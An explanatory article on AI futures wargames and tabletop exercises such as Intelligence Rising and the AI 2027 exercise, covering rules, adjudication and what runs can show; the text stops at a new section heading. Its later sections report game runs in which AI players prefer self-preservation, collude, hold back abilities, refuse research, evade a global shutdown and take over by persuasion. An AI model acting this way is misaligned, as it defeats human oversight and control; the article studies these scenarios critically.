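# Role-play games and public workshops on the future of AI: how they work and what their results show

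## What is an AI futures exercise, and how is one run?

An AI futures exercise is a game or structured discussion in which people work through several years of imagined progress in artificial intelligence. In most, the players play governments and AI companies, and in some a player plays an AI system. Researchers, think tanks and AI safety organisations have run such exercises since 2017, partly to train people who may face decisions like these and partly to explore what could go wrong. The results are vivid but hard to interpret, because an ending such as a treaty or a war may reflect how real leaders would behave, or it may result from the rules, the choice of players and the organisers' framing of the story.

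In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) explains that games of this kind last four to eight turns, each standing for one or two years. In every turn the players bargain and then choose their actions. They announce some actions to the whole table, such as a tax on technology companies, and pass others, such as an attempt to steal a rival's research, privately to the facilitator, who runs the session. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version in which all teams commit to their moves before any of them learns what the others have chosen. The facilitator works out what happened, sometimes using a random number, and opens the next turn with an update on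 the state of the world.

In the last update of the Cambridge game, set in 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, but most people were content thanks to a universal basic income and other social services. China was about to found a small city on Mars. Several sources had told the New York Times that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) now existed, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

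A debrief follows the last turn. The facilitator reveals whatever has stayed hidden. The players assess how well each role met its goals, discuss what surprised them and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues regard this as a check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. They also advise players to stay realistic during the game, but to let about one action in ten be something they would give only a 10% chance of happening.

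### Wargames, tabletop exercises and adjudication

A wargame is an exercise, not necessarily about war, in which people take opposing roles, make decisions and face the consequences. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), there is no generally agreed definition, but most definitions share a core. The one in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires players to make decisions, face an obstacle (a rival, a shortage, missing information) and then respond to the results. A run is one complete play of the game by one group. Every run turns out differently because different people make different decisions.

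In a tabletop exercise, which usually lasts hours, players take on roles and discuss how to respond to an unfolding scenario. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Organisers brief the players on their roles, powers and channels of communication. They then introduce "injects", which are pieces of news or requests that advance the story, and each team discusses what to do. This compresses an incident that would last weeks into an afternoon.

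*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a small exercise about AI called HAIWIRE, from the research group IQT Labs. The players manage a technology company and draw an incident at random. In one incident, the company's chess-playing robot has broken a seven-year-old opponent's finger at a tournament. The players agree on a response and then draw an "inject", a new development such as the news that employees are furious because they learned of the accident online. A game can take as little as twenty minutes.

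Whether HAIWIRE is a wargame depends on the definition. Hogan and Brennen count most tabletop exercises as wargames, and they allow wargames with a single player. The UK handbook quotes a stricter view from Rex Brynen, a political scientist at McGill University, who separates games from structured discussions in which actions have no consequences over time. HAIWIRE looks more like a discussion by Brynen's test, because the next card is random whatever the team has just decided. The Cambridge game counts as a game, because a theft in one turn changes what everybody faces in the next.

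Gruetzemacher and colleagues also distinguish exercises by size. A decision game gives players a prompt and some questions and takes an hour or two, while a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Tabletop exercises fall between the two, and most AI futures exercises are of this kind. A session of Intelligence Rising, the best-documented of them, takes about four hours with four to twelve players, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a guide from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

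Adjudication means deciding what an action achieves. Suppose the player acting as the American president nationalises an AI company. Under rigid adjudication, the facilitator applies rules and data the designers set beforehand, perhaps with a dice roll. Under free adjudication, the facilitator relies on judgement, and may decide that half the company's researchers resign. The UK Ministry of Defence also recognises semi-rigid adjudication, in which a person can overrule the rules' result, and consensual adjudication, in which players and adjudicators agree on an outcome. In a matrix game, the president's player must give several specific reasons why the nationalisation would succeed. Other players can argue that it would fail, and a short discussion leads to a ruling that binds everyone for the rest of the game.

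Free adjudication suits political questions, where no rulebook could anticipate every move. But it makes the outcome depend on one person's view of the world, as Avin and colleagues acknowledge of their early games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even with a more structured design, facilitators differed in how they resolved the nationalisation of a company. Rigid rules also depend on their designer's beliefs, but they put those beliefs on paper before play starts, so critics can examine them.

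### What a game can be evidence for

Elizabeth Bartels, who designs policy games at the research organisation RAND, sorted such games into four types in a 2020 dissertation. Hogan and Brennen explain that a game's type depends on whether the sponsor wants to understand a problem or address it, and whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage. The types matter here because a game can serve one purpose well and still be poor evidence for another.

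System exploration games draw out what experts believe about a problem and how it might develop. In May and June 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, ran five tabletop exercises that began with an authoritarian candidate winning the presidency. The 175 participants included former governors, cabinet members and generals. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a forum post, presents these exercises as a model for AI. They could reveal where experienced people expect institutions to give in to pressure. Because the organisers had assumed the candidate's victory, the exercises could not show how likely it was, and the Brennan Center made no prediction about the election. Similarly, an AI exercise that opens with rapid progress cannot show how likely that progress is.

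To learn whether a factor matters, designers can run a game under different conditions and compare the results. Hogan and Brennen did this with a crisis between two invented countries, using a language model to play both leaders and to adjudicate. They point out that this is strictly a simulation, because it has no human players. They gave each leader either a "dove" description, which put avoiding war first, or a "hawk" description, which put national aims first even if that meant war, and ran each combination twenty times. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, four with a dove and a hawk, and fourteen with two hawks. This is decent evidence that the leaders' instructions affected the outcome, but it is not an estimate of how often hawkish governments fight, and Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much faith in the raw probabilities. The result is also partly a product of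 the set-up, since the hawks' instructions permitted them to start a war.

Games that compare technologies have a similar weakness, because their results depend heavily on the numbers the designers enter. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues modified the rules and combat statistics of a commercial game to represent remotely operated and autonomous vehicles. Bartels argues in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, and recommends combining them with modelling and field exercises.

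Innovation games are used to find options nobody has considered. The standard example is the US Naval War College between the world wars, whose games helped the navy develop carrier tactics. In an essay on military education, Bartels argues that the new ideas came from years of repeated play, with staff varying the scenario, roles and rules and studying the results between games. A single afternoon's game can produce a clever proposal for an AI treaty, but playing it once barely tests whether the treaty would hold.

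Evaluation games judge players' choices against a standard, which can work against innovation. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) examines what predicts success when teams rehearse a cyber crisis. Such exercises can show whether a team responds as its instructors think it should, but a team that invents a better response outside the standard may lose marks. NATO Allied Command Transformation notes that some players refuse to make any decision for fear that others will judge it wrong.

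Teaching is a fifth purpose, and probably the most common one for AI exercises. Bartels describes a classroom version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. Students grasp the logic in ten or fifteen minutes because they feel the temptation themselves. But because the instructor chose the payoffs, betrayal by most of the class is not evidence that two governments racing to build AI face the same payoffs. Bartels also warns that more open role-plays can fix a false lesson firmly in players' minds.

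Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game, though they also use it to explore plausible futures. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the Naval War College advised designers to aim a game mainly either at giving commanders experience of making decisions or at giving them information for decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence still quotes this passage. McHugh's advice suggests caution when a teaching game's findings repeat the lesson its designers wanted to teach, though it does not rule out learning something from such a game.

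Some exercises aim to persuade, a purpose close to teaching. The Open Data Institute, a British organisation, developed Datopolis in 2015 and 2016 to change how the public thinks about open data, according to the innovation foundation Nesta. Its players trade, place tiles and learn the value of sharing information. A player who leaves convinced is evidence that the game persuades, but not that sharing data benefits a real city. CSER's first aim for Intelligence Rising is to make highly advanced AI and its risks feel more plausible to participants, so a rise in their concern after a session may likewise show only that the game persuades.

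### When role-play is the right tool

Role-play costs a good deal of expert time, so when is it worth using? Avin and colleagues draw on two answers. Edward Parson, writing in 1996, recommended it where the stakes are high and ordinary methods of decision analysis cannot cope with the complexity. Parson gave three conditions:

- the key outcomes depend on decisions by several actors who respond to one another;
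- the options open to them are ambiguous or poorly known;
- many complex organisations may have to work together.

The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong added two more conditions in 2001. Large changes should be likely, because a forecaster can extrapolate from the past to predict small ones. The decision-makers should also be in conflict, because opposition pushes players towards ideas they would not reach alone.

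AI development fits this list well because governments and companies react to each other and nobody has a settled set of policies to choose from. But designers who choose role-play because of the last condition, an expectation of conflict, will usually build conflict into the teams and their goals, so rivalry in the results comes partly from the design. In a later version, Avin and colleagues gave teams a limited supply of AI talent and welcomed the tension this created as a way to encourage more creative play.

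There is some evidence that role-play can predict decisions as well as stimulate thinking. Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Armstrong, whose work Avin and colleagues cite, found that both experts and novices forecast decisions in conflicts very badly when asked to imagine themselves in another person's position. Groups who took the roles and interacted came much closer to what the real parties had decided. The UK Ministry of Defence mentions related results from Green, while NATO Allied Command Transformation advises against using wargames alone to predict likely outcomes. These positions can be reconciled. Green and colleagues could compare their groups' decisions with those people had actually made. An AI exercise set ten years ahead has no actual decisions to compare with, so the accuracy found in those conflicts may not carry over.

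### Acting for someone else and speaking for oneself

In a role-play, people make decisions as someone else. A student who plays the Chinese president tries to choose as that president would, and the results are useful evidence about China only to the extent that the student succeeds. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people interpreted the same briefing material differently depending on their assigned role, so a player's statements in a session are a poor guide to that person's own opinions.

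Public workshops on AI futures ask ordinary people for their own opinions. Participants look at stimulus material, which may be a scenario, a film, an expert talk or a prototype, and then discuss, as themselves, what they hope for or would refuse to accept. The doubts about these workshops are whether the participants resemble the wider public and how far the material steered their conclusions.

Expert events often mix the two forms. Bartels mentions games at RAND Australia in which specialists brought their own professional backgrounds to a cyber incident. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) reports on a pilot workshop for experts on governing AI systems. The organisers used stories with defined roles and constraints, and found that these reduced unproductive "what if" debates. When reading a remark from an event like these, it helps to ask whether the speaker was playing a part.

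Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER in Cambridge tried out the first of these AI exercises, a role-play, in July 2017. Free-form games continued into 2019, when the tabletop version of Intelligence Rising appeared. An online version followed in 2020. IQT Labs released HAIWIRE in 2023 and Snow Globe, the software used for the hawk and dove runs, in 2024. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise and RAND's AI crisis exercises also date from the mid-2020s. The account of the violet teaming workshop came out in October 2026.

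## How does Intelligence Rising turn AI development into a game?

Intelligence Rising grew out of the three-player role-play of July 2017, which, according to CSER, "did not end well". Shahar Avin took part while visiting Oxford. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, his survey of ways to study the future of AI, singled out good scenario role-plays as an important method, and the development of the game followed directly.

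For the first two years, the game had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for. Avin and colleagues tried out roles such as presidents, generals, health officials, robotics and weapons firms, campaigners, academics and the United Nations. Sometimes the facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player beforehand, working out the role and the questions the player wanted to explore. The stories covered topics such as religion, social robots and the supply of computer chips, and one game often touched on five or more. But because the roles and moves differed every time, it was hard to see patterns.

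A five-day design workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 produced the first structured version of the game, which was played at a table. The team held a second workshop in February 2020, then moved the game online because of the pandemic, and online testing began that April. In-person games resumed in 2022, with players looking up the online materials on laptops and phones. That same year, a charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay was founded to look after the game. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which drew on the growing research into how governments might regulate the most capable AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their study of 43 games, so it describes play under the older online rules.

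By March 2025 the game was again played with cards and dice around a table. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes four teams, with companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek replacing the original ones, and says Google or another company can be added if enough people turn up. A full game took four to five hours and an abbreviated one could take about three, though Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that attempts to shorten it had not really worked. CSER counts five versions, including a free-form one for large groups and another for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

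The charity has since expanded beyond Intelligence Rising. In an article carried by The Living Library, Google DeepMind staff say that Intelligence Rising has had more than 250 participants and that they wanted to build on its example with a game about AI and science. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) announced a session on a role-play on this subject, Science 2030, with speakers from the charity, Google DeepMind and a British government research agency. A documentary also called *Intelligence Rising* follows a different wargame, which the British Council (2026) credits to the technology founder Marc Warner.

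### The rules, and what they ask of players

The 2019 tabletop version had eight roles in four teams. The Chinese team had a president and a defence minister, the US team had a president and a defence secretary, and the two company teams, Tencent and Alphabet (Google's parent), each had a chief executive and a head of AI research. Avin and colleagues chose this cast to see how relations between the two countries affect which technologies get built, and whether a government will pay for the damage its own national champion causes.

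Each team has four scores: hard power for military action, soft power for persuasion and legislation, cyber power for hacking and defending against it, and a budget for almost anything else. Teams spend these scores on actions, and successful actions can raise them.

Each team gets two policy actions per turn, which it can word however it likes. The limit creates what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an "attention economy", in which a president who uses one action on a naval crisis has only one left for AI. In the 2019 version, teams could keep their policy actions and research secret. The players' slides for the online version, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, require at least one policy action to be public. The designers wanted to know what leads a team to hide its research and how rivals behave when they suspect that it has.

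Each team holds some AI "talent", which stands for its researchers. In the online version, teams must assign all their talent every turn. Talent can go into research, which opens up new technologies, or into development, which turns available technologies into products and capabilities. Players therefore face a familiar business choice between gambling on basic research and making money from a product now.

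The technology tree sets the order in which advances can happen. The 2019 tree offered so many options that some players picked at random, some settled for the first decent one and others fixed on a distant goal. Avin and colleagues attributed this partly to the rules, but thought real decision-makers might also feel overwhelmed if AI speeds up AI research. The online version has only two lanes, each with four levels. One covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Two forms of radically transformative AI are at the top: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a system that pursues goals as an agent, and Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a broad collection of specialised services with no single agent in charge.

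The online version added "concerns", which are harms that AI products cause and players can try to reduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and produce concerns for governments to clean up, unless the governments act early. A government team that is always catching up is therefore experiencing something the designers intended.

Other harms affect everyone. The 2019 version tracked "world chaos", a catch-all score for instability that included the chance of AI hype distracting governments from inequality or climate change. The online version replaced it with a global stability score. If that score falls to zero, every team loses, so even a team that is well ahead has a reason to care about a crisis elsewhere.

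Politics can change a team's position too. A turn lasts two years, so an American presidential election falls in every second turn. A deal made with one administration may therefore have to last into the next. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

The early free-form games usually ran until radically transformative AI appeared, and nobody formally won. Under the rules in the online slides, a team wins if it gets one of its four scores three points above the next highest and keeps that lead for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. If anyone develops either without sufficient safety measures, everybody loses. In at least one online game, a roll of a ten-sided die settled whether the final system was safe, and players expected earlier safety research to improve the odds. Facilitators handled this step differently,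 according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which matters because it decides whether the game ends well or in catastrophe.

### One turn with numbers

In this example, Alphabet has five talent in the second turn of an online game. In the first turn, it completed the research General Language Model, which added one talent and unlocked a product, Prompt Continuation, worth one point of budget. The cards come from the online slides, but the talent and other scores are invented.

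In the online rules a six-sided die succeeds on a 5 or 6, so it fails two times in three. The 2019 rules give a project one die for each talent assigned to it. Combining the two, and assuming that a single success is enough, the chance that *k* talent will complete a project is

1 − (2/3)^*k*

which comes to 33% for one die, 56% for two, 70% for three, 80% for four and 87% for five.

Alphabet could put all five talent into the next level of language research and have an 87% chance of success. Or it could put three into research and two into Prompt Continuation, with a 70% chance of getting the research, a 56% chance of getting the product, and a 39% chance of getting both. The chance of ending the turn with nothing is 13% under either plan, because all five dice have to fail. Each extra die on a project adds less than the one before, so spreading talent around is better unless the team badly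 needs one particular technology that turn.

Meanwhile, China's cyber power has reached 6, and the next highest score is the United States' 3. China will win if that gap lasts a full turn. Suppose the United States spends both its policy actions on improving its cyber power, the facilitator rolls two dice for each, and one success adds a point. Each action has a 56% chance of success, so there is an 80% chance that at least one works and a 20% chance that the United States loses the game outright. The American team would also have no policy action left to respond if Alphabet did something alarming in the same turn.

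### What the structure gained and lost

CSER says that fixing the roles, resources and research options made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people participate fully and required less expertise from the facilitator. Avin and colleagues add that a constrained game gives a better chance of spotting patterns. Those patterns may or may not reveal anything beyond the game's rules.

Adding structure narrowed the game's world. Every player holds a powerful position, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the view from the margins. A union, a newspaper or a small country enters the story only if a player or the facilitator brings it in. The game also uses numerical scores to show players what counts. In a free-form game, a president might have been content with a prosperous, peaceful country. In the structured game, according to the online slides, a president wins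 by getting well ahead of the others or by building AGI or CAIS first.

Even in the first structured games, some players went beyond these limits by proposing products that were not on any card or founding new organisations partway through. Intelligence Rising is still only partly a board game, because players write their policy actions as free text and the facilitator decides what most of them achieve.

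### One game from start to finish

The facilitator and several players of one online game published their recollections of it, which differ in places. Two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The person playing China had played the game before.

Alphabet opened with research that would make new products and capabilities possible, and spent part of its budget on attracting talent. A round later, it turned to products to rebuild its budget. China made large secret investments from the first turn. Its dice rolls failed in the first two rounds, but the investments kept producing returns and gradually gave it a strong lead in cyber power. China also spent four points of soft power publicly pressing the United States and Alphabet to share their AI research in return for its efforts to be a responsible power.

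The American players wanted cooperation, so they began with a pledge to make all safety research public and then moved on to a broader treaty, the Singapore Agreement. Under it, the United States would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, and China would do the same with Tencent. The Americans thought this would stop the AI race, but at the end of the turn they realised that the companies run by the facilitator rather than a player would carry on.

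The treaty had another gap because China's player left a line out of a revised draft, and the American player signed in a hurry without noticing. The line, in an early draft, had committed China to a ban on hacking and to giving up one point of cyber power. Around the same time, Chinese and American ships sank each other off Taiwan, but the fighting died down quickly because the AI treaty depended on peace.

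Then China came close to winning on cyber power. To stop China, the Americans privately agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons, which breached their own treaty. Alphabet's player also researched human-level decision-making, which opened the way to AGI. The player reasoned that if somebody was going to build AGI, it should be the company with the most talent and safety research. By the time the Americans understood what Alphabet was doing, they had used both their actions.

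The game's rules explain much of this outcome, though it may also hold a lesson about treaties. The Americans broke the agreement because the game gives outright victory to a country that holds a cyber lead for two years, a condition with no obvious counterpart in the real world. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret and did it openly only because the procedure for secret actions was unclear. The facilitator thought a secret attempt would have been fairly plausible and an open breach less so.

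China's player responded by using three points of hard power against Alphabet's headquarters in California and seven points of cyber power against the company's servers and the American military response. The player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator said in a private call that other countries would condone the use of force. This shows how much influence free adjudication can give a facilitator, whose comment here helped turn a hacking campaign into an attack on American soil.

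The attack cut Alphabet to a single talent. Riots broke out in the United States, and a populist won the presidency. The American players offered to submit to a Chinese-led coalition, but the facilitator gave the offer poor odds and the dice roll failed. They then backed Alphabet's last attempt at AGI, which also failed. With one die, it would have had a 33% chance under the rule in the online slides. The new president launched nuclear weapons at China, but China's cyber forces were too widely spread for the strike to disable them.

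China now had its decisive lead. It chose CAIS over AGI and spent years checking the system before deploying it. The facilitator rolled a ten-sided die to determine whether the system was safe, and it was. China used it to secure communist rule over the world, which counts as a win under the online rules.

One of the American players was unsettled afterwards by how easily a slim chance of winning overrode the wish to cooperate. During the game, the player had realised that any safe winner was better than everyone losing, which was a reason to let China win. The player did not act on this, in order to keep the game fun and competitive, and later suggested adding an ending in which all the teams could win together.

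## How can a person play a superhuman AI?

Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, where AI systems appear only as products and risks. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built a tabletop exercise in which a player acts as the AI. That player must keep making the AI's decisions even after it becomes, in the story, far more intelligent than anyone in the room.

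The exercise follows the pace of progress in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI speeds up AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. According to the group's *About Us* page, play begins in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs at a superhuman level. China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. The group starts here because it considers this the last point in the scenario close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

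A session takes about four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Goldman (2025), in *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out*, describes a run with twelve players. The roles included the US president and chief of staff, the Chinese government and its AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company and its trailing rivals, company safety teams, outside safety organisations, the press and public, and the AI systems. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance calls the facilitator "Reality" in the invitation to its own session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. This person plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is truly uncertain, so most rulings depend on the facilitator's judgement rather than fixed rules.

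The AI Futures Project reports more than 30 runs, whose players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every area. Cyberattacks happen in every run, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs have escalated to a world war. The AI does what people intended in some runs and is misaligned in others, but the group gives no figures for these endings.

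No rulebook appears to be public, and one reader complained that the available summary held "precious little mechanical information". People who want to run the exercise fill in a form. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* advertises for a developer to build a version that millions of people could play, with language models in the other roles.

Local versions differ a lot. The Montréal group moved the start to January 2028. Parzival's, a Munich group, held the *AI Endgame Simulation Game* for 26 people, with ten-minute turns that each represented one month. The available roles included a single named model and a decentralised ecosystem of AI agents. Anyone pooling results would need to know which rules each run used.

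### An afternoon as the AI

Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety research, played the AI in the run with twelve players. He described it in June 2025 in a newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. A dice roll at the start set the AI's values. It was not evil, but it would choose its own preservation over what was right for humanity if it could not have both. Other players asked it for advice about superintelligence, which led to some awkward conversations. Then a second AI player, whom Adler had not expected, joined the game as a rogue system held by the Chinese government.

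Adler told Goldman he was most surprised that the biggest power struggle might be among AI systems, with humans on the sidelines. He concluded that people must monitor the messages AI agents send one another, since agents that can work together may begin to collude. He also recommended treating AI as security staff treat employees with privileged access. A company can build structures that stop a bad insider from doing serious harm, even though it cannot make sure that every insider is well-intentioned.

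The lesson about rivalry depends a lot on having two people play the two AIs, which gives each player a character to look after and a reason to compete. But in the scenario, China's AI starts as a stolen copy of the American one, and two copies of the same model might share enough goals to cooperate from the start. The run could show what a struggle between them might look like, but it is weak evidence that one would happen. The advice about insiders is better supported because it assumes only that an AI may have goals its developers did not intend.

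### Two cautious governments, two results

Thomas Kwa played in two runs that each gave one government unusual caution and competence. In one, the American administration was much more worried about AI than Kwa expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", the AIs won easily. The Chinese government was the worried and competent one in that run, and it regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AI player drew goals from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals.

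Kwa attributes this to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China would therefore accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. In the American-led run, China made a counterproposal but could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes a pause, it has little to offer the United States, which has more computing power and does not mind the risk.

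Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, especially by pushing harder for a deal early on, though he accepted that its position was difficult. He wanted to try the set-up again. Play starts only about nine months before superintelligence, so a government that spends its first two rounds on cautious diplomacy has used up much of its time.

Kokotajlo's objection matters because there was only one run of each kind. The runs may have differed in the AI's goals as well as in whether the government was cautious, and a bolder player representing China might have changed the result. Kwa also played under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids saying who took part or who said what, so outsiders cannot judge how much the particular players mattered. The argument about bargaining power is persuasive, but mostly because a reader can follow it without the game.

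The American-led run resembled a strategy the organisers favour. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the AI Futures Project says tabletop exercises helped inform the plan.

### What a human player cannot think of

Adler acknowledges that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have devised better plans than any of his. An AI player also has only half an hour, or ten minutes in Munich, to decide what an enormous number of copies of a system would do over one or more months.

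There is some direct evidence that people playing the AI miss good moves. In the scenario AI 2027, a company discovers that its most advanced system is misaligned, and the system does little to protect itself while managers decide what to do. A reader objected that such a system would have foreseen this, and listed several precautions it could have taken at fairly low risk. One of the scenario's authors replied that nothing like this had happened in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The author considered some of the precautions riskier than the reader did, but still called the objection the best so far. If a reader with time to think can find moves that the people playing the AI missed over several games, a superhuman system should find more, so a human victory in one of these games may just mean that the AI was played badly.

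Players also bring human motives to the role. In one run, every AI was misaligned, and all of them refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the American AI stopped contributing to research until the company put people the AI trusted in charge. In a third, an aligned AI kept holding back its abilities. The other players did not know it was aligned, and the Western players were horrified because they thought it was misaligned. Its player explained afterwards that the aim had been a smooth transition.

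These are sensible things for a thoughtful person to do in the AI's place, and a real system might do them too. But it might also reason, as AI companies do now, that a rival will go ahead if it doesn't. Training that rewards an AI for research could also incline it to believe that its successors will be safe. A player in a game like the second one called that game unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values.

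Designers must also decide how many AIs each player represents. A reader of Kwa's account argued that the future will hold thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because copies of one model pursue different ends when users give them different instructions. The reply was that computing power is very unevenly spread. In Kwa's game, the five largest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so one to four main factions were a fair approximation. That defence works as long as the copies inside a company's data centres act together, but in the same game, AIs with different instructions often came into conflict.

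### Making up for the player's limits

Organisers can try to close the gap between the player and the part, but each method brings in an error of its own.

A facilitator could give the AI player extra information, such as the other teams' private plans. This is easy to do and fits the story, since an AI that helps run a company's cybersecurity could read much of the company's internal traffic. But information is a poor substitute for intelligence, since a player who knows the president's plan may still respond to it badly. It also means that people cannot keep secrets from the AI, so the game cannot test whether a company could plan a shutdown without its own AI finding out.

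Alternatively, the facilitator can grant successes. The player names an aim, such as winning over an official, and the facilitator rules that the AI achieves it without anyone having to work out how. This removes the player's limits, but makes the AI as powerful as the facilitator believes it should be. Kwa found that an AI could in effect take over by persuasion quite early, once everyone who mattered had AI advisers and the AIs could exploit disagreements among people. Kwa was not sure that real systems would be so persuasive, and if they are not, endings that depend on such persuasion are unrealistic.

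*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay by one of the players, describes a run in Washington in which the AI went rogue so openly that governments agreed to switch off every AI system in the world. That took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because a superintelligence would probably find a way to expand its power through manipulation, hacking or "something we'd never even think of".

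They may have been right, since a system much more intelligent than people could well surprise them. But the players didn't play out the AI's recovery. They assumed it based on what they already believed about superintelligence, so the defeat is evidence of little beyond those beliefs. A group that thought an AI on a few hidden machines would struggle to get computing power could have played the same moves and declared a human victory.

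A group may play a superhuman AI better than one person can. In *The Treacherous Turn*, a role-playing game with published rules, the players jointly portray a single artificial general intelligence. They plot as a misaligned AI in the modern world while the game master controls the humans who oppose them (Kokotajlo, 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*). A group will come up with more ideas than one person and can check them for flaws. Another proposal would give the AI role to a large online audience, who could work on its plans in parallel while the players in human roles are busy talking. But people in a group disagree, compromise and take time to explain their ideas, and copies of one model may do much less of that. *The Treacherous Turn* also leaves the human side with too few people to plan for it, because one game master has to think for all of humanity.

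Dice deal with a different part of the problem. When a player draws the AI's goals at random, neither the player's taste for villains nor the organisers' mood on the day decides whether the AI is hostile, and the other players have to act without knowing. But someone must still choose the odds. If only misaligned AIs take over, then

P(takeover) = P(misaligned goals) × P(takeover, given misaligned goals)

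Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that misaligned AIs take over in 80% of the games they appear in. If half of all draws produce a misaligned AI, 40% of games end in takeover. If a quarter do, 20% end in takeover, even though nobody has played differently. The same arithmetic applies to any set of games, so a reader who doesn't know the real odds of drawing a misaligned AI cannot separate the players' contribution to the results from the designers'. Dice can also settle whether a plan works, but they cannot produce a plan that no player has thought of.

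Some organisers avoid the problem by having no one play the AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players form a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. However, whoever writes the crisis decides what the AI does before play begins.

### Games for dozens of players

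A megagame is a role-play for dozens of people, usually in teams that negotiate simultaneously around a large room. *Age of Intelligence* describes one held in Amsterdam on 3 December 2024 for thirty students, teachers and staff. Five teams represented major powers and technology companies, with unequal budgets and pools of talent. Participants also played an environmental activist and an investigative journalist, who could put pressure on any team. The game ran for nine rounds in three hours. In one round, a cyberattack grounded all air traffic, so the teams could no longer send representatives across the room.

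The Amsterdam teams competed over AI and its ethics, and the game master introduced events. One player remarked how easily morals slip when people pursue material goals. Players also described the game as chaotic. The organisers see this as part of the format's value, since nobody can follow everything that many competing teams are doing. This resembles a real crisis fairly well, but it also makes it hard to work out afterwards why anything happened.

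The Endgame, which the designer D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley, included an AI team. About forty people played over three rounds, with three players each for the AI, the general public and investors. Some people were unsure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or human criminals using a powerful model, which are very different opponents. The public's players had little to do for two rounds and then attempted a coup against the American government, which the game never resolved. The main limit on what a team could try was the game master's patience, because the game had no budgets or other resources to restrict it.

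A game designer who played that test set out to design a fuller version but struggled to decide how anyone should win. Points for controlling a share of the world's data centres make little sense if a superintelligence might kill everyone. One option was to give each faction public goals, with everybody else losing if the AI reached its goal first. The other was to have no winner and see what happened. The designer found this more scientific but worried that it would be unsatisfying to play. The game of Intelligence Rising recounted earlier shows a risk of the first option, because the Americans broke their own treaty to stop China from winning on points. Without goals, though, players have to decide for themselves what their faction wants, and a bored player may start a war to make the game more exciting.

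The same designer wanted the AI to start weak and become almost unstoppable at the higher levels, arguing that an even contest would be a poor analogy for the real danger. Players would feel how late a warning can come, but they could not learn from such a game whether AI power really grows that way.

Size and length do not seem to determine how much people learn from a game. One person played both The Endgame, which took an hour and a half, and an AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours, and tentatively thought they had learned about as much from each. Both games frustrated this player because, when someone tried something inventive, the outcome depended on a quick ruling from a game master who had no time to think it through.

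## What do AI crisis exercises ask officials and companies to decide?

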